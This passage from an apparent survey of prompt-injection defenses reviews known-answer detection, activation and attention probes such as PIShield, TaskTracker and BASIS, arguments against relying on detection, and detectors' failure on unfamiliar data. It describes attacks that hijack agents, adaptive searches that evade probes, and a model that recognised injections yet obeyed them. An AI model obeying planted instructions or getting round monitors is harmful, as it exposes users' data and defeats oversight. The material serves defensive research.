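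Choudhary and colleagues add that fine-tuning made things worse, since the original Mistral 7B missed far fewer of these attacks. That comparison is weak evidence because the original model also failed to repeat the key for 79% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks. The argument from the formula doesn't depend on this comparison.

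#### Could more training repair it?

Choudhary and colleagues doubt that adding such attacks to the training data would fix the problem, for two reasons. An attacker can express the same idea in a practically unlimited number of ways, and training covers only some of them. The training goals also conflict, because the model has to follow injected instructions readily except when doing so would produce the key. An attacker can look for cases where the model gets this exception wrong.

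They don't report trying to retrain DataSentinel, so this argument hasn't been tested directly, but existing tests support the first reason. Liu and colleagues had already tried a hand-written attack with much the same aim, and DataSentinel caught every instance, but the later attack mostly succeeded. Training might well block any particular version without removing the weakness.

Other repairs have problems too. Keeping the detection instruction secret doesn't help enough, because the instruction still differs from any real user's task, and a text can affect a model differently under each. Checking every part of a text separately takes too many model calls for long documents, and assumes that the injected instruction would look like an ordinary attack on its own.

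MELON avoids the secret key and checks the agent's real action. But it also relies on a proxy, since it assumes that a planted instruction will lead to similar tool calls in the masked run and the real run. In some of the attacks it missed, the masked run fetched information the agent already had, which shows that the calls can differ without anyone trying to make them differ.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that removing the flaw from known-answer detection would require the detection model to stop following injected instructions, which would turn it back into an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. They think it is more promising to look at how a model arrives at its output, including which parts of the prompt it attends to.

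## The case for reading the protected model's activations and attention

Known-answer detection and MELON both evaluate a text by what a model writes or does after reading it. Other researchers look at the numbers the model computes before it writes anything. They argue that a model must process a planted instruction as an instruction before it can obey it, and that this processing must leave a trace inside the model. A detector that looks for this trace does not depend on whether the model also repeats a secret key.

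Reading the protected model's activations and attention takes little extra compute, because the model produces them anyway when it processes its input. They are also specific to that model. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) point out in *Get my drift?* that different instructions matter for different models, since some models can decode a format such as Base64 and others can't.

### Activations, attention and linear probes

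Like the encoder in a small classifier, a chat model updates each token's vector in every layer. The vector at a given layer may contain a few thousand numbers, which are the token's activations. Each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last input token's vector can reflect the whole input. The first word of the reply also depends most directly on that vector, so most of the detectors below read it.

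Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that, at the last token, one head puts 0.7 of its weight on the user's instruction, 0.2 on an email and 0.1 on formatting marks. If the email contains an injection, the split might become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the head would draw mostly on the attacker's text.

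A linear probe turns an activation vector *h* into a score:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

To compute *w* · *h*, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *w* · *h* + *b* is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. To train the probe, a developer runs the model on clean texts and on texts with injections, records *h* for each, and fits *w* and *b* with the same cross-entropy loss that small classifiers use, without changing the model's own weights.

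The developer usually fits one probe per layer and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary, so it works only if the model already represents the two kinds of text differently. That difference might reflect instructions, but it could also reflect length, topic or some other accident of the training data.

### PIShield

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this design almost unchanged. It is much simpler than DataSentinel, which three of the same researchers worked on. It gives the external text to Llama 3.1 8B without the user's request and applies a probe to the last token's activation at layer 14.

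The 10,000 clean training texts came from short task inputs and from Wikipedia passages of up to 10,000 words. Another 10,000 texts contained an instruction from a public collection, either alone, at the end of a short text or at a random point in a Wikipedia passage. At a threshold of 0.5, the average FPR was 0.5% over six sets of clean text, and the average FNR was 1.4% over eight sets of attacks.

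When Zou and colleagues tried the probe on the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, no layer gave good results. This supports the idea that the probe detects something models learn when they are trained to follow instructions. The last layer wasn't the best, perhaps because it is too specialized in predicting the next word.

Like DataSentinel, PIShield does not receive the user's request, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate instructions in data. Their clean test texts rarely contained such instructions, so the 0.5% figure barely measures how often this happens.

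### TaskTracker

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues developed mostly at Microsoft, does take the user's request into account. It records the last token's activations once after the request alone and again after the request and the external text, then subtracts:

Δ = *h*(request followed by text) − *h*(request)

A linear probe then scores Δ instead of *h*. Both inputs end with a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, which is meant to strengthen the signal. The model never writes the list. In a preliminary test on Mistral 7B, probes on single layers did just as well without this prompt.

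The training examples combined questions and other simple tasks with Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which contained an extra harmless task. The test examples also included coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, while the first layer reached only 0.62 to 0.83.

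Two further tests on a small model, Phi-3, checked whether the probe only reacted to a sudden change of subject. In the first, the injected task was another question about the same paragraph, and the AUROC was still 0.999 at the middle layers. The second compared injected questions with clean texts that contained the same questions as ordinary prose. The probe's AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7, little better than chance, but 0.997 at layer 23. The later layers apparently distinguish an instruction to the model from a question that is just part of the text.

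Abdelnabi and colleagues also asked Mixtral, a larger model, to summarize 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions to a chatbot. They used a second version of TaskTracker, which measures the distance between the "before" and "after" states. The average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean texts and 1.57 for injected ones. For the conversations, it was 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in it. A classifier that read only the conversations couldn't have told these two cases apart, because the conversations were the same in both.

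On the main test set, TaskTracker had an AUROC of 0.996, Microsoft's Prompt Shields 0.988 and Prompt Guard 1 0.974. (Prompt Shields doesn't give customers a score, so the researchers presumably used an internal version.) On about 13,000 private examples with longer documents, several languages and tool use, TaskTracker scored 0.934, Prompt Shields 0.959 and Prompt Guard 1 0.728. Retraining on similar data raised TaskTracker's score to 0.989.

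### Attention Tracker

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) read attention instead of activations. They noticed that during an injection, certain attention heads shift weight from the original instruction to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect. The effect was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

Most heads don't show the effect, so the first step is to find those that do. Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple override attached. For every head, they measured the total weight on the original instruction, and kept the head if

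mean(clean) − 4 · sd(clean) > mean(attack) + 4 · sd(attack)

where sd is the standard deviation. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. The detector's score, called the focus score, is the average weight that these heads put on the instruction:

focus = (1 / number of heads) · Σ over heads of Σ over instruction tokens of attention weight

Attention Tracker flags an input when its focus score is low. On deepset's injection dataset, the few selected heads in Llama 3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.986, while averaging over all heads gave 0.821. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset data and 0.99 to 1.00 on OpenPromptInjection. The method needs no training beyond the choice of heads.

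### Error rates at a fixed threshold

The main results for TaskTracker and Attention Tracker are AUROCs, not error rates at a fixed threshold. Zou and colleagues ran both methods alongside PIShield and two detectors from earlier sections. The table gives the range of results across four sets of short texts and two sets of long documents.

| Detector | FPR, short | FPR, long | FNR, short | FNR, long | Seconds per text |
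|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0.03 |
| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71–86% | 9–69% | 22–34% | 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 53–100% | 0% | 0.04 |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% | 0–1% | 0% | 0.75 |
| PIGuard | 0–3% | 0% | 26–100% | 100% | 0.01 |

Attention Tracker flagged almost every long document and missed most of the attacks in short ones. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data barely lowered the focus score, but these documents were up to 10,000 words long. Attention weights add up to 1, so documents that long probably leave less weight for the instruction. Zou and colleagues found no single threshold that worked well on all four sets of short texts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests Attention Tracker on agents, proposes replacing the threshold with linear discriminant analysis, a simple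 trained classifier.

PIShield's lead is partly due to its training data. It was trained on passages of up to 10,000 words, whereas TaskTracker was trained on single paragraphs. On the attacks from TaskTracker's dataset, TaskTracker missed 3% and PIShield missed 6%. The long-document attacks were also fairly easy to detect, because Zou and colleagues inserted the same instruction three times in each document.

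### Instructions that serve the user

*AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses the setup-steps problem with a classifier that uses three labels instead of two: no instruction, an instruction aligned with the model's existing task, and a misaligned instruction. The classifier is trained on attention features, and only the third label counts as an injection.

The AlignSentinel paper reports nearly zero false positive and false negative rates for its detector on both direct and indirect injections in every domain tested. On direct injections, Attention Tracker and Prompt Guard labeled almost all the misaligned instructions benign, while DataSentinel flagged far too many harmless texts. A two-label version of AlignSentinel, which grouped aligned instructions with ordinary text, also beat the other detectors but performed worse than the three-label version.

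This is consistent with the idea that attention reflects how the text relates to the request. But the results come from the developers themselves, and attacks that stay close to the user's task could be hard to label, as they probably are for AlignmentCheck.

### Present or obeyed

All these detectors look for any injection in the text, even one the model is about to ignore. Abdelnabi and colleagues think a detector should flag ignored injections too, because no instruction in data should ever influence the model, and because predicting which attacks will succeed is harder. TaskTracker's distances were about the same whether or not the model had carried out the injected task.

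Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, take the opposite view and try to predict whether the model will obey. For each attention head, BASIS computes the instruction's share of the weight at the last token:

ρ = S(instruction) / (S(instruction) + S(data) + ε)

S is the total weight on each part of the prompt, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the invented example above, ρ falls from about 0.78 to 0.33 when the injection appears. Two linear probes take the ratios from all the heads as input. The existence probe is trained on clean and injected texts, while the breach probe is trained only on injected texts, labeled by whether the model obeyed. BASIS blocks a text only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Like MELON, it is meant to let failed attacks through, but it doesn't run the model a second time.

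Qin and colleagues tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment analysis, translation, summarization and reading comprehension. The existence probe and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model, which suggests that these injections were easy to spot. The full system flagged no clean texts. It missed 6.8% of the attacks that worked and blocked 18.4% of those that would have failed. On translation, the hardest task, it blocked 30.7% of the attacks that would have failed.

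With a basic prompt for sentiment analysis, 322 of 500 attacks failed against Qwen3 8B. Attention Tracker blocked all 322, while BASIS blocked 12.4% of them and missed eight of the 178 attacks that worked. When the prompt restated the task and added explicit safety rules, all 500 attacks failed. BASIS then blocked almost none of them, while every other detector in the comparison blocked at least 91%.

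The two probes rely on different parts of the model. For Qwen3 8B, the existence probe typically used about ten attention heads, and the breach probe used 100 to 300. Among injected texts, the existence score predicted obedience with an AUROC of 0.707, and the breach probe reached 0.953. Training a probe to predict obedience matters more than the two-stage design, because a single probe trained this way on all the texts reached 0.949.

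Known-answer detection can also miss injections that the model doesn't obey. In the same study, its AUROC was 0.98 on Gemma 2 2B but 0.50 on the Qwen3 models, which repeated the key whether or not the text contained an injection.

### What each signal tracks

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign texts in the same format, with a trusted task followed by external content. Another language model judged every response twice, and a further pass settled unclear cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response did what the attacker wanted, and 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

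Besides PIShield and Attention Tracker, Gupta and Tembey tested three signals from other research:

- The exposure probe, which Dong and colleagues designed, reads activations just before the reply and predicts whether an agent has just received an injection.
- The role-confusion score, based on work by Ye and colleagues, measures how much the external text looks like a system message inside the model.
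- J-lens, an interpretability method from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model might be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on features such as how strongly "injection" and "fraud" appeared.

The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same benign texts.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
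|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield had the highest AUROC on failed attacks and Attention Tracker the highest on successful ones. Gupta and Tembey argue that a blatant injection is easy for a model both to recognize and to refuse, so a probe for recognition does best on attacks that would fail anyway. Attention Tracker measures how much the reply will draw on the external text, which is closer to what makes an attack succeed. This explanation fits the exposure probe less well, because its training labels, like PIShield's, recorded only whether an injection was present.

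PIShield's low scores for successful attacks are worrying, because a low average FNR could hide failures on the attacks that succeed. However, Gupta and Tembey didn't test PIShield as designed. They fitted the probe on 680 pairs of texts instead of 20,000 examples, and gave it the user's task along with the external text. Every prompt therefore contained an instruction, which probably made the injected ones harder to detect. That could explain why the scores were low overall, but not why successful attacks were harder to detect than failed ones on both models.

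Successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or source, as Gupta and Tembey acknowledge. They had replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with versions that worked, strengthened by adding the same directive to each. Attention Tracker also sometimes blocks failed attacks, and it blocked all of them in the sentiment test by Qin and colleagues. Those were mostly stock attacks on short tasks, so both results can be right, but "tracks obedience" then describes only how Attention Tracker behaved on one set of texts.

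An experiment by Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, also suggests that a model can recognize an injection and still obey it. The experiment used Qwen3 8B and covered 634 agent turns where the exposure probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

### Access to the model

A developer who rents a closed model through an API can't see its activations or attention. Hung and colleagues suggest that providers could publish focus scores, and Zou and colleagues suggest running PIShield on a small open model in front of the closed one. The second option is practical because it takes about 0.03 seconds per text. But the original argument no longer applies, because the small model may react to a text differently than the protected model does.

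Even with full access to a model, reading its attention may make it less efficient to run. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with a less optimized form of attention because the optimized software doesn't expose the full table of attention weights. Probes on activations don't have this problem.

A probe also works only for the model whose activations it learned from, so a new model needs a new probe. Supporters reply that retraining takes little data. TaskTracker reached an AUROC of 0.9986 with 5% of its training data, though that was about 40,000 examples. Both BASIS probes kept an AUROC above 0.95 with 100 examples in a test on one model and task, but the breach probe needs fresh labels showing which attacks the new model follows. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether a probe survives further fine-tuning of the same model. They suggest keeping a separate, stable model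 for detection, which has the same drawback as PIShield's small open model. Like small classifiers, probes can also lose accuracy on datasets left out of their training.

### Attacks on the probe

Activations and attention depend on the input, so an attacker can try to find a text that hijacks the model while keeping the detector's score low. Abdelnabi and colleagues handwrote two attacks to make the injected task look like part of the user's task. For both, TaskTracker's distances stayed far above those for clean texts. Two wordings are a weak test, but the researchers also entered TaskTracker in the LLMail-Inject contest so that others could attack it.

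Zou and colleagues gave their simulated attacker full access to the protected model, the detection model and the probe. A gradient-based search then adjusted the injected instruction so that the probe would label the text clean and the protected model would give the attacker's chosen reply. PIShield missed 2% of the resulting texts on one dataset and none on the other three. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict, because whatever makes a text work as an instruction also makes it easier to detect.

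The attacker had the strongest possible access, but the search used only one method, 100 steps and 100 short examples per dataset. The paper also doesn't report how many of the optimized texts would have hijacked the model. If few would have, the search may have been too weak to test the probe.

Qin and colleagues do report this for BASIS. Their attacker could see the probe scores and used two search methods against each of two probes, with 50 attacks per combination. In three of the four combinations, nearly all the attacks worked on the undefended model, and BASIS blocked every one that did. With only 50 attacks, a true miss rate of about 6% could still produce no misses.

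The fourth was a gradient-based search against the breach probe. Of the 50 attacks, 45 worked without a defense and 12 of those got past BASIS, so the attack success rate was 24% of all 50. The rate for ordinary attacks was 0.6%. BASIS blocks a text only when both probes agree, so an attacker needs to fool only one. The whole test used one model, one task and one prompt template.

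## The case against relying on detection

Every detector described so far misses some injections, and skeptics doubt that better detectors will solve this. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) made this argument in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, soon after he coined the term "prompt injection". People had proposed using a model to check each incoming text for an injection, or each reply for signs that one had worked. Willison thought it was easy to find examples where such checks worked, and often just as easy to find a counterattack.

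Willison wrote in a 2022 post that a fix that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will find the other 1%. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that vendors of guardrail products often claim to catch 95% of attacks, but that in web application security this is "very much a failing grade". He accepted in the 2022 post that 95% might be good enough for some applications, and that it may not matter if a user who types something malicious gets a strange answer in private.

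The skeptics' case has four premises, and a reader can accept some without the others.

### Detectors give probabilities

When a prompt injection gets past a detector, the developer can retrain the detector on that text but can't tell which other texts would also get past. SQL injection, by contrast, has a complete fix. With a parameterized query, the developer sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. If an attack still succeeds, the developer forgot to parameterize a query and knows how to correct it.

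*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that experiments can show that a defense is broken but can't prove that it is robust, no matter how many are run.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) distrusts AI-based protections for a slightly different reason, their non-determinism. That isn't quite right for small classifiers, since a fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score. The reason to distrust these classifiers is that nobody can list in advance the texts that will score below the threshold.

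### Attackers can choose the text and try again

A detector's true-positive rate is an average over the attacks in a test set, but a real attacker doesn't pick from that set at random. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) discusses an *Economist* article that compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they couldn't trust their iron. He thinks the comparison fails for security because an attacker looks for the weak point, while a weak beam fails by chance.

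Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks and every attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − 0.95^n

This is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. The table gives the same calculation for better detectors.

| Miss rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of a miss | Attempts for a 90% chance | Average number of blocked attempts before the first miss |
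|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 19 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 999 |

Sending 45 emails costs almost nothing, and even 2,302 would be a small spam campaign.

Real attempts are not independent, so the table may overstate or understate the detector's effectiveness. It overstates it if the attacker can see the results and keep only the changes that lowered the score. A text that gets past the detector once will also tend to get past it everywhere else it is used.

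The table overstates an attacker's chance of success if the attempts resemble each other, because near copies tend to fail together. In an extreme case, one attacker in twenty has a method that always works and the other nineteen have methods that never do. The average miss rate is still 5%, but a randomly chosen attacker has a 5% chance of success whether they make one attempt or 45. The defender may also block an attacker's account after a few failures.

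How much attackers learn depends on their access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about the target model, including its weights, from those who see only its output scores and those who see only its final output. An attacker who plants text in a web page often sees even less. If they are trying to steal data and none arrives, they can't tell whether a detector blocked the text, the agent ignored it, or no agent opened the page.

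However, such an attacker can practice first on a downloaded classifier or through an account with a hosted service, and then plant only what worked. In their automated attack on detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the detector's score and verdict after each attempt. They defend such generous assumptions as standard in security, where a defense should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Their success rates apply to a determined attacker and will overstate the danger from an average planted web page.

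### Detectors are neural networks too

In 2022, Willison's favorite counterattack against detection was a prompt by Marco Bueno that contained one instruction for the protected model and another telling any injection detector to report nothing. The second instruction could work only on a language model judge, because small classifiers don't follow instructions. But an attacker can still search for wording that those classifiers score as benign.

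Nasr and colleagues got past all four injection detectors they tested, and report that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. They compare this to earlier research on image recognition, in which attackers fooled a classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time.

Two neural networks can have the same kind of weakness without failing on the same texts, as the judge and the small classifiers in *Confidently Wrong* showed. An attacker needs a text that gets past the detector and still hijacks the protected model, so a detector can make a working attack harder to find, but it can't ensure that none exists.

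### Some injections look like ordinary requests

The fourth premise would be a problem even for a careful human reader. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT, an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a reorganization. Among several routine tasks, the email asked for an employee's name and address and claimed the assistant had permission to submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in tests where the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

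OpenAI says that "AI firewalling", which puts a classifier between the agent and the outside world, doesn't usually catch attacks as developed as this email. The classifier would have to recognize a lie, often without the facts it needs to do so. A colleague might know that the company has no such compliance system, but the email doesn't show that. OpenAI is reporting its experience and gives no detection rates.

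Nasr and colleagues also found that many of the attack texts that worked in their tests were not obviously harmful and didn't openly override the user's instructions. A detector could catch them only by flagging many more benign texts. Willison had warned about such false positives in 2022. Early web forums often removed anything that looked like HTML to keep out malicious scripts, which left members unable to discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate his post about injection.

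Showing a detector the user's request gives it only some of the missing context. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, imagines a software package whose setup notes tell a coding agent to run a second package before testing the code. The user asked for the tests, and fetching extra files first is a normal step. Only someone who knows that the second package steals data could identify the instruction as an attack.

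### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even if some injections will always get through, developers can limit the damage they do. David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. He argues that developers can't fully fix this problem in a language model, as they can in an ordinary program.

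He therefore wants developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. He recommends that a model processing a text have no more privileges than the person who wrote the text, a rule taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant would lose access to any tool the stranger shouldn't be able to use. He also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" injection, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

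Willison's own rule deals with data theft. An agent is exposed if it can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can send information out, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. He thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. The ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests for this purpose. Willison approves of it because its rules appear to be fixed and not to depend on a model's judgment.

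OpenAI also limits actions in ChatGPT's ordinary settings. If the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. This check depends on where the information is going, so it doesn't have to detect the email that caused the transfer.

Such limits don't protect the reply. OpenAI warns that an injection can still affect an answer's accuracy in Lockdown Mode. The caterer's limerick and a false claim about a competitor's food would both still appear in the summary.

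### The reply from layered defense

Defenders of detection can concede that no detector gives a guarantee and still argue that detectors are worth using. Zabihi (2025), whose company Superagent sells guard software, writes that Willison was "mostly right at the time" because early tools were brittle. By "early tools" he means simple classifiers that labeled text as malicious or not, and general models told to act as guards. Many current detectors still fit one of those descriptions, so the defense is more convincing when it doesn't depend on improvements in the tools.

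One argument concerns the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an agent obeys 10% of the injections it reads. Without a detector, an attacker needs 7 attempts for an even chance of success. A detector that misses 5% of attacks cuts the chance per attempt to 0.5% and raises the number of attempts to 139. Two such detectors would raise it to about 2,800. These figures assume that the agent and the detectors fail independently. The benefit is much smaller if injections that succeed against one also tend to succeed against the others.

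In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI also argues for making attacks require steadily more effort and resources, in this case attacks on its Atlas browser. It thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser's agent, and uses the successful attacks to retrain the agent and improve the monitoring around it. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. The attacking model has access to the agent's reasoning and outsiders don't, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks first.

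Many real attackers may never try such elaborate attacks. Even Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defense, because they are easy to deploy and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The researchers don't estimate how common such attacks are, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Failed attacks also give the defender information. By the table above, an attacker facing a 5% miss rate sets off 19 alarms on average before first succeeding. David C recommends detailed logging because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and failed tool calls can expose them early. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also lists automated monitors that scan for attempts and block them in real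 time.

Alarms are less useful when false ones far outnumber real ones. A detector with a 1% false positive rate that screens a million benign texts a day produces 10,000 false alarms, and 19 real ones would be hard to notice among them. An attacker who has practiced elsewhere may not set off any alarms.

Defenders can also point out that fixed rules fail too, and Willison's own posts contain several examples. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only certain addresses, but made an exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources included an expired domain, which security researchers registered and used to receive customer data.

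Anthropic removed the exception and Salesforce corrected its list, which fits Willison's view that a faulty rule can be definitively repaired. But neither company had prevented the leak, so a fixed rule isn't a guarantee either unless someone has thought of every way around it. Strict rules also make an agent less useful. Stuckey says Lockdown Mode is for people at elevated risk, not for everyone.

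### Whether a dangerous action may depend on a detector

Few people on either side object to using a detector as an extra layer. They disagree about whether a system should rely on it to prevent dangerous actions. Suppose an agent pays invoices and the bank accepts transfers only to a fixed list of suppliers. If the detector misses an injection, the worst result is a wrong payment to a known company. Without the list, the same miss can send the money to the attacker.

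Whether to rely on detection also depends on the kind of loss. A detector that stops 95% of attacks could prevent most of the damage from thousands of small frauds, even if some succeed every week. It is much less reassuring for a company protecting one critical secret, because a single successful attack is enough to leak it.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the model's context, but warns that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. Anthropic nevertheless lets a classifier decide which tool calls to block in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier reviews each call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, where a user would otherwise have had to approve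 them.

Anthropic defends auto mode's classifier by comparing it with the people it replaces. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in a controlled study the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands while paid testers stopped 13.6%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He still objects to the 11% of dangerous commands it misses, wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger has since got past auto mode in a small number of trials.

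Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Although the testers did badly, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that people review more carefully when asked about a whole plan instead of every command.

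## Do detectors work on text unlike their training data?

Most detectors have done much worse when researchers tested them on text from sources other than their training data, and a detector that did well on one new source has often done badly on another. Most published scores don't measure this. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of seven detectors, most studies report a single score on examples held back from the collection that supplied the training data.

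### Why a random split flatters a detector

Suppose a developer combines 20 attack wordings with 500 attacker goals to make 10,000 injections, then adds 10,000 benign texts from an archive of office email. The developer shuffles all 20,000, trains a classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. No test text appears in the training data, but each of the 20 wordings appears there about 400 times. A classifier that has memorized the wordings will get a nearly perfect score, and so will one that has only learned that office email is benign. Both could fail on an office email containing an injection that someone else wrote and worded differently.

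A benchmark score means even less if the test texts have leaked into the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks, and names contamination as a possible cause. The study covered moderation models, but developers of injection detectors also train on public datasets, so their scores could have the same problem.

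### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split inflates the results. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, indirect injections, and benign prompts and emails. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of four open models.

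In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin randomly split the collection into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin tested each dataset with a probe trained on all the other datasets.

| Model the probe reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
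| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random benign text outscores a random attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%, though the resulting AUROC of 0.912 may still sound good.

Part of the fall may come from pooling the results in the second column, because each dataset's scores come from a different probe and the probes may not use the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But accuracy on single datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell. On one balanced set of injections and benign prompts, the Llama probe's accuracy was 94.5% when its training data included other examples from that set and 69.1% when it included none. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on the password attacks, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another mixed dataset.

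The cross-validation scores did not predict these losses. When trained without InjecAgent, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. A larger model didn't reliably help, since probes on Llama 3.3 70B caught 29% or 65% of the same attacks, depending on the layer.

### What the probes had learned

To see what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one recognizable thing, such as role play or email formatting. A linear classifier trained on the features gives each feature *j* a weight w_j. Fomin compared this with w_j^(−i), the weight that the same feature gets when dataset *i* is missing from the training data:

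r_j = min over *i* of [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when all the datasets are present, 1.8 without the office emails and 0.1 without the password attacks. Its retention *r* is then 0.1 / 2.0, or 0.05. The weight depends almost entirely on one dataset, and Fomin calls such a feature a shortcut.

Shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma, using a cut-off of 0.5. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7. A separate classifier gave more direct evidence that the features reflect the source dataset. It correctly identified a text's dataset from the features 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign texts, so recognizing the dataset is often enough to get the label right.

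Removing the shortcuts doesn't close the gap. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because the classifier relied on other features instead. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data also failed to close it. One of them, which removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, raised accuracy on the LLMail-Inject attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The information that identifies a text's source therefore seems to overlap with the information that marks it as an attack.

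### Existing guardrails on indirect attacks

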